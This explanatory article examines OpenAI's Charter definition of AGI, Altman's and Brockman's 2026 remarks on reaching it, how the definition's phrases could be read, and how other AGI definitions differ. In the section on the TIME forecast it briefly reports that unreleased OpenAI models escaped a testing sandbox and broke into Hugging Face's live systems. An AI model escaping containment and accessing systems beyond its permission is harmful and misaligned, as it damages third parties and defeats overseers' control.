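# OpenAI's definition of AGI and what declaring an internal AGI in 2026 would mean

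## What OpenAI's leaders said about AGI in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, rather than one that does a single thing well, such as playing chess. There is no agreed definition. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's stated mission is to build AGI that is safe and benefits everyone.

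In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that the company would have an internal system deserving to be called AGI by the end of the year. About a week later its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his own view OpenAI had already reached AGI. Neither man announced a finding by the company. For years such a finding would have changed the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest partner. The two companies dropped that part of the contract in April 2026, but much commentary still assumes it applies.

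### OpenAI and some basic terms

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, a co-founder, credits Altman with proposing that form and argues that no existing corporate structure fully fits what the company is trying to do. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Since October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, which is legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. What Altman or Brockman tells a journalist is not a decision by either body.

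An AI model is a program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until its output fits the data. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results. OpenAI sells access to some of its models. An internal system is one it has trained and may use itself but has not released to customers.

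An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, with little instruction. Agents can also work together, as 16 did on a research-level mathematics problem at an OpenAI demonstration in 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models with each other or with people. Some benchmarks resemble written exams, while others test whether an agent can complete tasks in ordinary desktop software.

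### The forecast in TIME

Altman's forecast of AGI within about four months comes from a long article by the technology journalist Alex Heath, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), which TIME published on 26 August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic had overtaken it in annualised revenue that summer, by roughly $65 billion to $40 billion, and Altman conceded to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in the first and largest stage of training. In a serious safety failure during a cybersecurity test, unreleased OpenAI models had also escaped from their sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then froze or slowed some of its research and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, so part of the work that might produce AGI was on hold when Altman made his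 forecast.

Altman's exact wording of the prediction is hard to establish because reports of it differ. eWeek quotes several of his remarks to TIME but only paraphrases this one, as an internal system "the company would call AGI". The headline of a Japanese report on the news site Ledge.ai, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), refers to a system that "can be called AGI", without specifying who would call it that. The forecast also circulates in the first person, as a system that Altman himself would call AGI.

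The versions of the remark differ on whether OpenAI or Altman would call the system AGI. The first suggests a future official position, while the second is Altman's forecast of his own opinion. Since only paraphrases are available, it would be rash to read the remark as a promise that OpenAI will declare anything. All the versions include a deadline and a system inside the company, but their test is whether someone is willing to call it AGI, and none mentions a measurement.

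According to the summary of TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese article of 6 September, OpenAI "executives" said that the company had covered 80% of the distance to AGI and expected an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. The summary names nobody, and the Chinese word could refer to one executive or several, so there is no good reason to attribute the figure to Altman. It is also unclear what the 80% refers to, since the Charter definition contains no scale for measuring progress towards AGI.

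Altman was more specific about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then about to release. He expected it to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and added, "That's a very AGI-like thing." eWeek reports that he said this to TIME, while Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) places the remark at a preview for important customers that Heath attended. The two accounts are compatible, since Heath wrote the TIME article. Altman was describing one ability, and calling it "AGI-like" is weaker than calling the model AGI. His forecast also suggests that he didn't think Astra qualified, because Astra already existed when he made it and he still gave himself until December.

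### Altman on the word itself

By then Altman had been criticizing the term for more than a year and a half. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI had a five-level scale of AI progress, and he said you could find people who would call any one of the levels AGI. He hoped the levels would describe progress more specifically than a yes or no answer about AGI. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Sun's *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (2025).

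Fortune (2025) found this retreat striking. AGI was in OpenAI's founding mission, had helped the company raise billions of dollars, and underpinned its partnership with Microsoft. The term still had legal force then. Fortune also cited Wired's reporting on an argument inside OpenAI over whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI later.

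Altman's estimates of when AGI would arrive, or had arrived, also shifted. After OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central's headline put it. Later, but apparently still before Astra's release, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that the company's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. It is hard to find a consistent threshold in these remarks. They conflict unless Altman was using "AGI" in different senses, which is roughly his own criticism of the term.

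He dismissed AGI most bluntly days after the TIME article, on the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would look at current models and conclude that it had arrived. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

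Heath also hosts that podcast. A sentence of Altman's about AI safety mattering more than any company's momentum appears both in eWeek's account of the TIME interview and in the blurb for the podcast episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. The forecast and the dismissal may well come from the same round of conversations, so they don't show that Altman changed his mind between 26 August and 1 September.

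Altman can consistently dismiss the term AGI and still predict that OpenAI will soon have a system he would call AGI. But if the term is as poorly defined as he says, outsiders learn little from his prediction about what that system will be able to do. They learn mainly that he expects the next models to be much better, which he told Axios on 2 September without using the term. He promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", called current models superhuman in many of their capabilities, and said he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on.

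Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI is a marketing term when Information Age put this to him. But he doubted that the term was meaningless to OpenAI, which he thought needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Astra works directly in a computer's software much as a person does, filling in forms and moving between programs. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors in the company's largest training run so far, and for the first time earlier models played a large part in supervising the training. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties the company's safeguards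 to measured levels of dangerous capability. The company had slowed the release for more safety testing.

Brockman himself raised the larger claim of AGI at a briefing for reporters. He granted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, whom Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman also imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was really created. He thought the answer would be around this time, and that "it might be about this model".

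A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

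The press reported Brockman's remarks in different ways. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), attributed the claim to Brockman. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed to the company itself the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI but that its president personally thought the point had come. Horne's version fits the exchange best. When asked directly about a formal declaration, Brockman explained why the term no longer had a formal use. He did not explicitly say no, but a company that meant to declare AGI would very likely have done so in response to that question.

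Brockman may not have been talking about Astra when he said "we're there." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to judge whether this model meets the definition. Either way, he went further than Altman, who a week earlier had still described AGI as something that would happen in the future, inside the company.

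Reactions were mixed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark on which Astra had scored very highly, saw meaningful progress but would not claim that the model was AGI. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become, and found him flippant given how much OpenAI had done to give the term its significance. The newsletter Tech Trenches objected more sharply that OpenAI had welcomed the "AGI era" without showing how Astra met the definition still in the company's Charter. It also counted 129 days between the end of the AGI payment trigger in the Microsoft contract and Brockman's welcome, but acknowledged that the timing proves nothing about motive.

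Altman's statement to TIME was a forecast, which can be tested at the end of the year only to the extent that it is clear what would count as success. Brockman presented his "we're there" as an opinion. Neither was an AGI declaration, which would be a formal finding by OpenAI that a particular system meets a particular definition.

OpenAI does not appear to have declared an internal AGI by early December 2026. The best evidence is Brockman's answer on 3 September, and there is less evidence for the months since. Altman gave a long interview on 29 October, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), but its published list of topics does not include AGI. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that, at an Amazon cloud conference in Las Vegas on 1 December, he predicted that progress would keep accelerating through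 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be smarter than anything else humanity knows of in the universe. That prediction goes beyond the Charter's definition of AGI, but the report does not mention any finding that an existing system is AGI.

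## The definition, phrase by phrase

To determine whether it had built AGI, OpenAI would need a standard to test a system against. The obvious candidate is the definition in its Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more concrete than a phrase like "human-level intelligence" because it ties AGI to work that employers pay for. But almost every word can be interpreted in more than one way, and some of those interpretations could change whether a system passes.

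### The wording since 2018

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition on 10 April. Eight days later Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave the full text to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. The definition is identical in the copy that OpenAI posts today. It is an aside in the mission statement that explains what the company means by AGI. The rest of the Charter adds nothing to the definition, which specifies no comparison group, cost limit, rule for counting work or date.

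The Charter's definition stayed the same in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) set up a profit-making arm and made the Charter's aims its first obligation. Elsewhere, the company has described AGI in several other ways. Announcing Microsoft's investment later that year, OpenAI described a far more demanding standard, a system able to master a field "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one person. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Altman's essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, is looser still. It calls AGI "a weakly defined term" for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields".

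In a footnote to a December 2024 post about its corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) also restated the Charter's phrase in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". TIME quoted the singular version a few weeks later as the company's historical definition. The posted Charter still uses the plural, "systems", and the difference matters.

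Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept OpenAI's mission but did not define AGI. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online compared that April 2026 document with the Charter and found less emphasis on a future AGI and more on present concerns. Altman had already gone further on the Big Technology Podcast, saying of AGI that "we never defined that", as quoted by Windows Central. This is literally false, because OpenAI had published a definition, but it is closer to the truth if he meant that the definition can't settle a hard case.

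None of the other descriptions replaced the Charter's. If OpenAI declared AGI based on one of them, it would be using the term in a different sense from its mission statement.

### "Highly autonomous"

On a strict reading, a highly autonomous system takes a broad aim and does everything else, including working out what needs doing, detecting its own mistakes and stopping when it should. On a loose reading, it only has to finish a task that someone else defined, without step-by-step help.

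An agent that can work alone for a whole day, but needs a person to choose its goal in the morning and check its results in the evening, passes the loose test and fails the strict one. Needing some outside direction shouldn't by itself disqualify a system, though. Most employees have a manager who sets their goals, and a junior accountant is a capable worker even though a partner signs off the accounts. A fairer test is whether the system needs more direction and checking than a competent person would need in the same job.

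The reason for the checking then matters. A hospital might require a doctor's signature because the law holds a doctor responsible, and that requirement isn't evidence about the quality of the reports. If the doctor has to check them because one in ten is dangerously wrong, the doctor is still doing part of the work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own attempt to measure economically valuable work, gives a rough idea of how big that part could be. Its benchmark tasks came from work that professionals had done in their jobs. They took an expert seven hours on average, and graders needed more than an hour to compare the finished pieces of work. Checking one document is different from comparing several, but a reviewer who worked at that pace would spend perhaps a seventh of the time the task used to take, which is a large saving but still leaves the reviewer with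 a real job.

Choosing the goal is harder to measure. In GDPval, the experts wrote the full context into each request, but the researchers acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to find out what to work on. The models did worse when they were given less context. A high score on tasks with full context would therefore support a claim of autonomy only in the loose sense.

"Autonomous" could describe what a system is able to do or what its owners allow it to do. Ability is the more natural reading, since the rest of the definition is about performance. In OpenAI's 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, people continue to set direction, make tradeoffs and apply judgment as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI may still expect strict autonomy, because the plan describes the role people ought to keep, and they could keep it even with a system that was able to manage without them.

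### "Systems"

"System" could mean a single trained model or, more loosely, anything OpenAI can assemble, including several models, a web browser, a code interpreter and a team of agents that divide up a job. The hard case is a product in which one coordinating agent hands work to dozens of others, some of them specialists.

There are good reasons to count a model's tools as part of the system. We judge accountants on the work they do with spreadsheets. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter, so they were already testing models with tools.

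The plural creates a bigger problem. Suppose a thousand separate programs each outperformed people at one trade and could do nothing else. Together they would be "systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but none of them would be general. The singular wording of December 2024 rules them out, but the plural wording does so only if "general" in the name is part of the test, as it probably should be. A team of agents can then still count if it works as one system that a user can give any of the jobs in question.

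Another question is whether the system must already have a skill or may learn it. In 2019, OpenAI described a system capable of mastering fields, which suggests learning. The commentator Miessler, paraphrasing Altman, describes AGI as a smart co-worker you can train to do anything. New employees need training too, so it would be odd to fail a system for needing a week with a company's manuals. But if OpenAI's engineers had to spend six months adapting it to each new occupation, much of the generality would be coming from the engineers.

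### "Outperform humans"

The verb "outperform" sets a higher bar than several of OpenAI's other descriptions, because a system "at human level" only has to match people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) identifies the choice between matching and exceeding people as one of the main reasons different definitions lead to different routes to AGI. GDPval's headline measure was the share of a model's deliverables that graders rated as better than or as good as the human's. A model could therefore score 100% by tying on every task, without outperforming anyone.

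*Which* humans is less clear. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined comparison class at all, because people differ in education, experience and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. On this view, one-sentence definitions of AGI based on human ability fail in principle. That seems too strong for a definition about work. Employers compare workers every day, and someone applying the Charter could simply name a comparison group. The trouble is that OpenAI has not named one, and the candidates are far apart:

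- The average adult is a poor choice, because most adults cannot read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement at all. A system could beat them while being useless to a hospital or a law firm.
- The ordinary worker in each occupation is a more sensible minimum.
- Experienced professionals are harder to beat. The experts in GDPval needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged 14.
- The best person in each field is the hardest comparison, and the one closest to the "world-expert level" of 2019.

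The Charter also gives no guidance on whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools, as people increasingly do. The question would hardly have come up in 2018, when the Charter was written. Patwardhan and colleagues compared models with unaided experts when they estimated savings in time and money. If the humans may use last year's model, the standard rises with every release, because a new system has to outperform a person and an AI working together.

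Whether a system outperforms a person can also depend on cost. Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract for $500, system A does a better review for $5,000, and system B does a slightly worse one for $5. If only quality counts, A outperforms the lawyer and B does not. Yet most clients would keep the lawyer rather than pay for A, and plenty would switch to B. At equal cost the results might reverse, since $500 pays for a hundred attempts by B, and someone could pick the best. Patwardhan and colleagues tried a small version of this by sampling four answers and having a model choose among them.

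Cost matters particularly for an internal system, because a company can run a model internally at a price no customer would pay. "Outperform" by itself suggests quality, but "economically valuable" makes it strange to ignore price completely. A reasonable strict test would require better work at no greater cost than a human's, while a loose one would require only better work.

Even quality is hard to judge. Two human experts grading the same GDPval comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so a narrow win over people may reflect the graders' tastes. Averages also hide rare disasters. A system that writes a better prescription than a doctor 999 times in 1,000, and a lethal one the other time, outperforms the doctor on average, but no hospital would judge it by that average. Clark told Congress in 2018, in the testimony to which he attached the Charter, that AI could make mistakes that seem alien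 to its developers, and that these might keep it out of areas that require ironclad guarantees.

One could also demand evidence from the labour market. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scored competing definitions of AGI on how well they would work as public standards. He concluded that economic definitions can't be clearly applied to current systems without evidence that AI is actually substituting for labour. That standard is hard to meet for a model that no customer has used. The Charter's word "outperform" doesn't require such evidence, since a system could be better than people at a job before anyone uses it for that job. But without that evidence, the claim rests on tests, and Aguilera Briones is right that the result depends heavily on which people, tasks and conditions the testers choose.

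### "Most"

"Most" ordinarily means more than half, although some people take it to mean "nearly all". Deciding how to measure the work is harder, because an economy's work can be counted in tasks, occupations, hours or wages, and a system could do more than half by one measure but not by another.

The usual starting point in the United States is O*NET, a Labor Department database that breaks about 900 occupations down into some 18,000 tasks. Counting tasks is simple, but it gives a task that fills much of someone's week the same weight as one that comes up twice a year. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates each task's share of workers' labour from survey answers about how often they do it, then totals the results across the US economy. Of roughly 8,500 tasks, the 425 that cost employers most accounted for 51.2% of all wages. In principle, a system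 that outperformed people at only those tasks would cover most work by wages but a twentieth by number of tasks.

The exact figure is uncertain because O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore had to assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long to do once. The lopsidedness is probably real, because task frequencies in their data range from once a year to once an hour, and one would expect durations to vary far less.

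Occupations are the hardest unit to satisfy if covering an occupation means doing the whole job. In June 2023, Altman said that the systems of the time were "very good at doing tasks" but not good at whole jobs (Mollman, 2023). Those systems are long out of date, but counting tasks still gives a different result from counting occupations. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to label every O*NET task by whether it could be done remotely. It classed 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. A system that could do every remote task and nothing else would therefore do about a third of all tasks, but the core of only about an eighth of occupations.

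The Charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages, hours or tasks. There is some case for wages, because the phrase is "economically valuable work" and wages are at least a crude measure of what work is worth to an employer. There is also a case for hours, since people usually measure an amount of work in hours. Tasks are the weakest candidate, because their number depends on how finely the compilers of a database happened to divide them.

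### "Economically valuable work"

Nursing, plumbing, cooking and driving are economically valuable, so the plain reading includes physical work. A looser reading counts only work done at a computer.

OpenAI's own measurements have so far used something like the narrower scope. To choose the occupations for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, counting an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, after weighting, were digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earned about $3 trillion a year. The first version left out manual work and tasks that depended on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The researchers list these as limitations and do not present GDPval as a test for AGI, so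 it would be unfair to read a new definition into their choices. But anyone who cited such a benchmark as proof of AGI in the Charter's sense would be leaving out a large part of the economy without saying so.

A loose reading of the Charter probably can't leave out physical work altogether. Google's definition, as *Pathways to AGI* quotes it, concerns "most cognitive tasks". OpenAI could have included a word like "cognitive" but didn't, and adding it now would change the definition.

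A nursery worker who looks after a child adds to GDP, but a parent doing the same work unpaid at home does not. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a definition built on economic value assumes other kinds of work are less valuable, which is a moral judgment rather than a technical one. The objection is fair, though OpenAI was at least open about the choice. In practice, people who apply the definition will count paid work because that is the work they have data on.

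The Charter doesn't specify which economy it means either. Nearly all the figures that follow are American, but OpenAI's mission concerns "all of humanity", and the mix of work differs a good deal between countries. A system that could only do desk work would cover a smaller share of jobs worldwide than in the US.

### A worked example, and some real figures

An invented economy shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose that desk work makes up 40% of all hours and 55% of all wages, because desk jobs pay better than average. The rest is physical and in-person work. Now suppose that a system outperforms people at 95% of desk work, spread evenly across low-paid and high-paid jobs, and at nothing else. Its coverage is:

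- by hours, 0.95 × 40% = 38%
- by wages, 0.95 × 55% = about 52%

The system passes if work is measured by wages but fails if it is measured by hours. Getting better at desk work would not make it pass by hours, since desk work accounts for only 40% of them. The pass by wages is fragile, because the system would fail both measures if its share of desk work fell below about 91%.

Pay differs in the same direction in real economies, though less neatly. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Such jobs are a reasonable proxy for those that software without a body could reach, though it does not follow that software can do any of them well. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET's surveys to rule out occupations that met any of 15 conditions, such as most workers being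 outdoors every day or handling objects being very important. They call the result an upper bound. The 37% includes 98% of the 8.8 million US teachers, and would fall by about six points without them.

Bouquet and Sheffi's figures come closer to the invented ones. They used an older classification of tasks that a language model could help a person do in half the time or less, without loss of quality. Tasks that would need special software built around the model made up 42.0% of US labour and 51.2% of the wage bill. (The second figure matches the one for the 425 costliest tasks by coincidence.) Tasks that would need only a plain chatbot added about another 15% to each. Speeding a person up is a much weaker condition than outperforming that person, so these are estimates of where AI might help, not of what it can do alone.

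The table applies the same hypothetical system, one that outperforms people at 95% of the work in question, to each of these boundaries.

| Work inside the boundary | Share of jobs or labour | Share of wages | Covered at 95% | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work in the invented economy | 40% | 55% | 38% and 52% | By wages only |
| US jobs that people can do entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 46% | 35% and 44% | No |
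| US tasks exposed through special software (Bouquet and Sheffi) | 42% | 51% | 40% and 49% | No, narrowly |
| The same, plus tasks exposed to a plain chatbot | 57% | 66% | 54% and 63% | Yes, by both |

So whether a system meets the definition depends as much on what counts as desk work as on whether work is measured in hours or wages. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, a system could do every remote job in America better than people, and those jobs would still account for less than half of wages. Under the broadest of the other definitions of desk work, a system that did all of it better than people would qualify by a wide margin.

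Epoch AI suggests that such estimates differ partly because people accepted remote versions of services during the pandemic that they would normally want in person. A study from that period could therefore count more work as remote than a study of what a computer could take over in ordinary times. *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues, 2025) measured actual remote work instead. It found that in October 2020, 31.6% of continuously employed Americans always worked from home, and 53.5% did so at least occasionally. Whether a majority worked remotely therefore depends on whether partly remote jobs count.

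The share is often lower outside America. Dingel and Neiman put it above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. They warn that they applied descriptions of American jobs to other countries.

### The moving target

All of these shares describe work at one point in time, and they can shift as work changes. According to a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) reprinted, Altman said in August 2025 that the trouble with defining AGI as AI that can do a significant amount of the world's work is that the nature of work keeps changing.

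A system limited to computers has more of the economy within reach today than when OpenAI wrote the Charter, partly because of a shift to remote work that has nothing to do with AI. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021), the share of US workers in occupations that needed no physical presence rose from 35% in 2003 to 42% in February 2020. A second index, based on how much people used email, phones and memos, rose from under 10% to almost 50% over the same years. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 600 million job postings in five English-speaking countries and found that the pandemic set off a lasting shift to remote work.

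Automation itself is the more awkward cause, because work that machines take over tends to become cheap and can shrink as a share of the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of farming, which made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies and now makes up 1–2% in the United States. A farming machine that outperformed people at "most economically valuable work" in 1800 would, with the same abilities, outperform them at very little of it now.

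But the share does not always shrink. Powered looms made cloth far cheaper, and textiles became a *larger* part of the British economy, because people bought so much more of it. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Epoch AI uses a standard model in which output depends on remote work and all other work. If each kind of work earns what it adds to output, multiplying the amount of desk work by *m* changes its income relative to other work as follows:

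new ratio = old ratio × *m*^((σ − 1)/σ)

In the invented economy, the old ratio is 55 to 45, and AI multiplies the amount of desk work by ten. If σ is 0.5, which Epoch AI treats as a pessimistic lower bound, the exponent is −1 and desk work falls from 55% of the total to about 11%. If σ is 4, which a large review of research suggests may be roughly right for skilled and unskilled labour, the exponent is 0.75 and the share rises to about 87%. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at 55%. A forecast that automated work will lose value therefore depends on σ, which economists do not know for AI.

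Those shares include income that goes to whoever owns the AI, so they do not show what happens to human wages. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* says that work a technology can take over tends to lose value in the labour market, while work it cannot do but that still has to get done tends to gain value. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains one mechanism for this, the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which a product depends on several essential steps and one weak step can spoil it.

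For example, suppose ten people each do one step of a job, and each gets it right 90% of the time. If all ten steps must be right, the job succeeds about 35% of the time. If one person improves to 95%, the success rate rises by about two percentage points. But if AI does the other nine steps with 99% reliability, the same improvement by the remaining person adds about 4.6 points. The last human task is then more than twice as valuable, although the task itself is the same.

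If the list of economically valuable work is continually updated and weighted by what employers still pay people to do, no AI system could ever meet the definition, however capable it became. Tasks would drop off the list as AI took over those it does better, leaving, more or less by construction, the work at which people still have the advantage.

Fixing the list at 2018 avoids the trap but creates a milder problem. The more the economy changes after 2018, the more a pass would show that AI is good at the jobs of the past. The sensible compromise is to use the work people were doing shortly before the system arrived, and to state the date. This is a little easier with an internal system, because a model that no customer has used can't have displaced many workers yet, though its predecessors may have.

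### The strictest and loosest coherent readings

A reading of the Charter's phrase is coherent here if it accounts for every word and some possible system could satisfy it. That excludes the constantly updated list, which no system could satisfy, and a test of desk work alone, which leaves out part of the phrase.

On the strictest coherent reading, a single system must do all the essential tasks of more than half of the world's paid occupations, counting physical ones. It must do each task better than the leading people in that occupation, at no greater cost and with no more direction or checking than they need. Those occupations must also account for more than half of all hours worked and more than half of all wages. The occupations counted are those that existed just before the system came into use.

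Under the loosest reading, a collection of models, agents and tools that works as one system must complete tasks that a person defines and later checks. Qualified judges must prefer its results to those of an ordinary worker in the occupation more than half the time, regardless of cost. The tasks must account for more than half of wages in one large economy at a stated date. A system that works only on a computer can therefore pass only if desk work accounts for more than half of all wages. That is the case in the invented economy but not in the United States, according to Dingel and Neiman's figures.

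## How other definitions of AGI differ

The Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, while most other definitions are based on mental ability and one influential definition is based on how efficiently a system learns. Definitions based on work and on mental ability are both almost as old as the term. According to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel then popularised it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

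### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and her co-authors at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, and then proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. It ranks systems by how they compare with people on most non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
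| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A skilled adult is someone who already has the skill in question, so a system that writes English essays is compared only with people fluent in English. The Charter doesn't specify a comparison group. The tasks must also include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues think level 2 best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

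Morris and colleagues put the Charter definition at level 4 of their scale. That is reasonable if "humans" means the leading people in each field, but if it means ordinary workers, level 2 is closer. The scale leaves out physical work, which the Charter includes on a plain reading. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant when it published the definition three years earlier.

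"Levels of AGI" raises two objections to defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear price. The definition also seems to require deployment, because a system creates economic value only once somebody uses it, and deployment can fail for legal or social reasons unrelated to ability. Under the paper's approach, a system counts as AGI if it has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The paper also rates autonomy on a separate scale, because an owner may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. OpenAI's Charter makes autonomy part of the definition.

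The ladder came without a test. Morris and colleagues expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks at a given level, though probably not all of them, and left the figure open. A later Google DeepMind team, which included Morris and Legg, worked on the measurement. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

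- perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others

Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people a system beats in each of ten faculties. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness, but Burnell and colleagues do not name a profile that would count as AGI. They want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile in all ten.

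The new comparison group is easier to beat on specialist tasks. The median adult with a secondary education knows little law, whereas the 2023 ladder would compare a system's legal work with that of people with legal skills. Nobody can yet say how much this matters in practice, because the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Good tests are still scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

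### Scores against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach and reports real scores. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and his many co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus.

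"A Definition of AGI" bases its definition on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. It gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only four points out of ten for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories. That last ability covers things like recalling what a user said yesterday or still applying a correction from last week.

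In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out about a year before Astra. The 57% score therefore shows where AI stood in 2025 and is not a measure of current systems.

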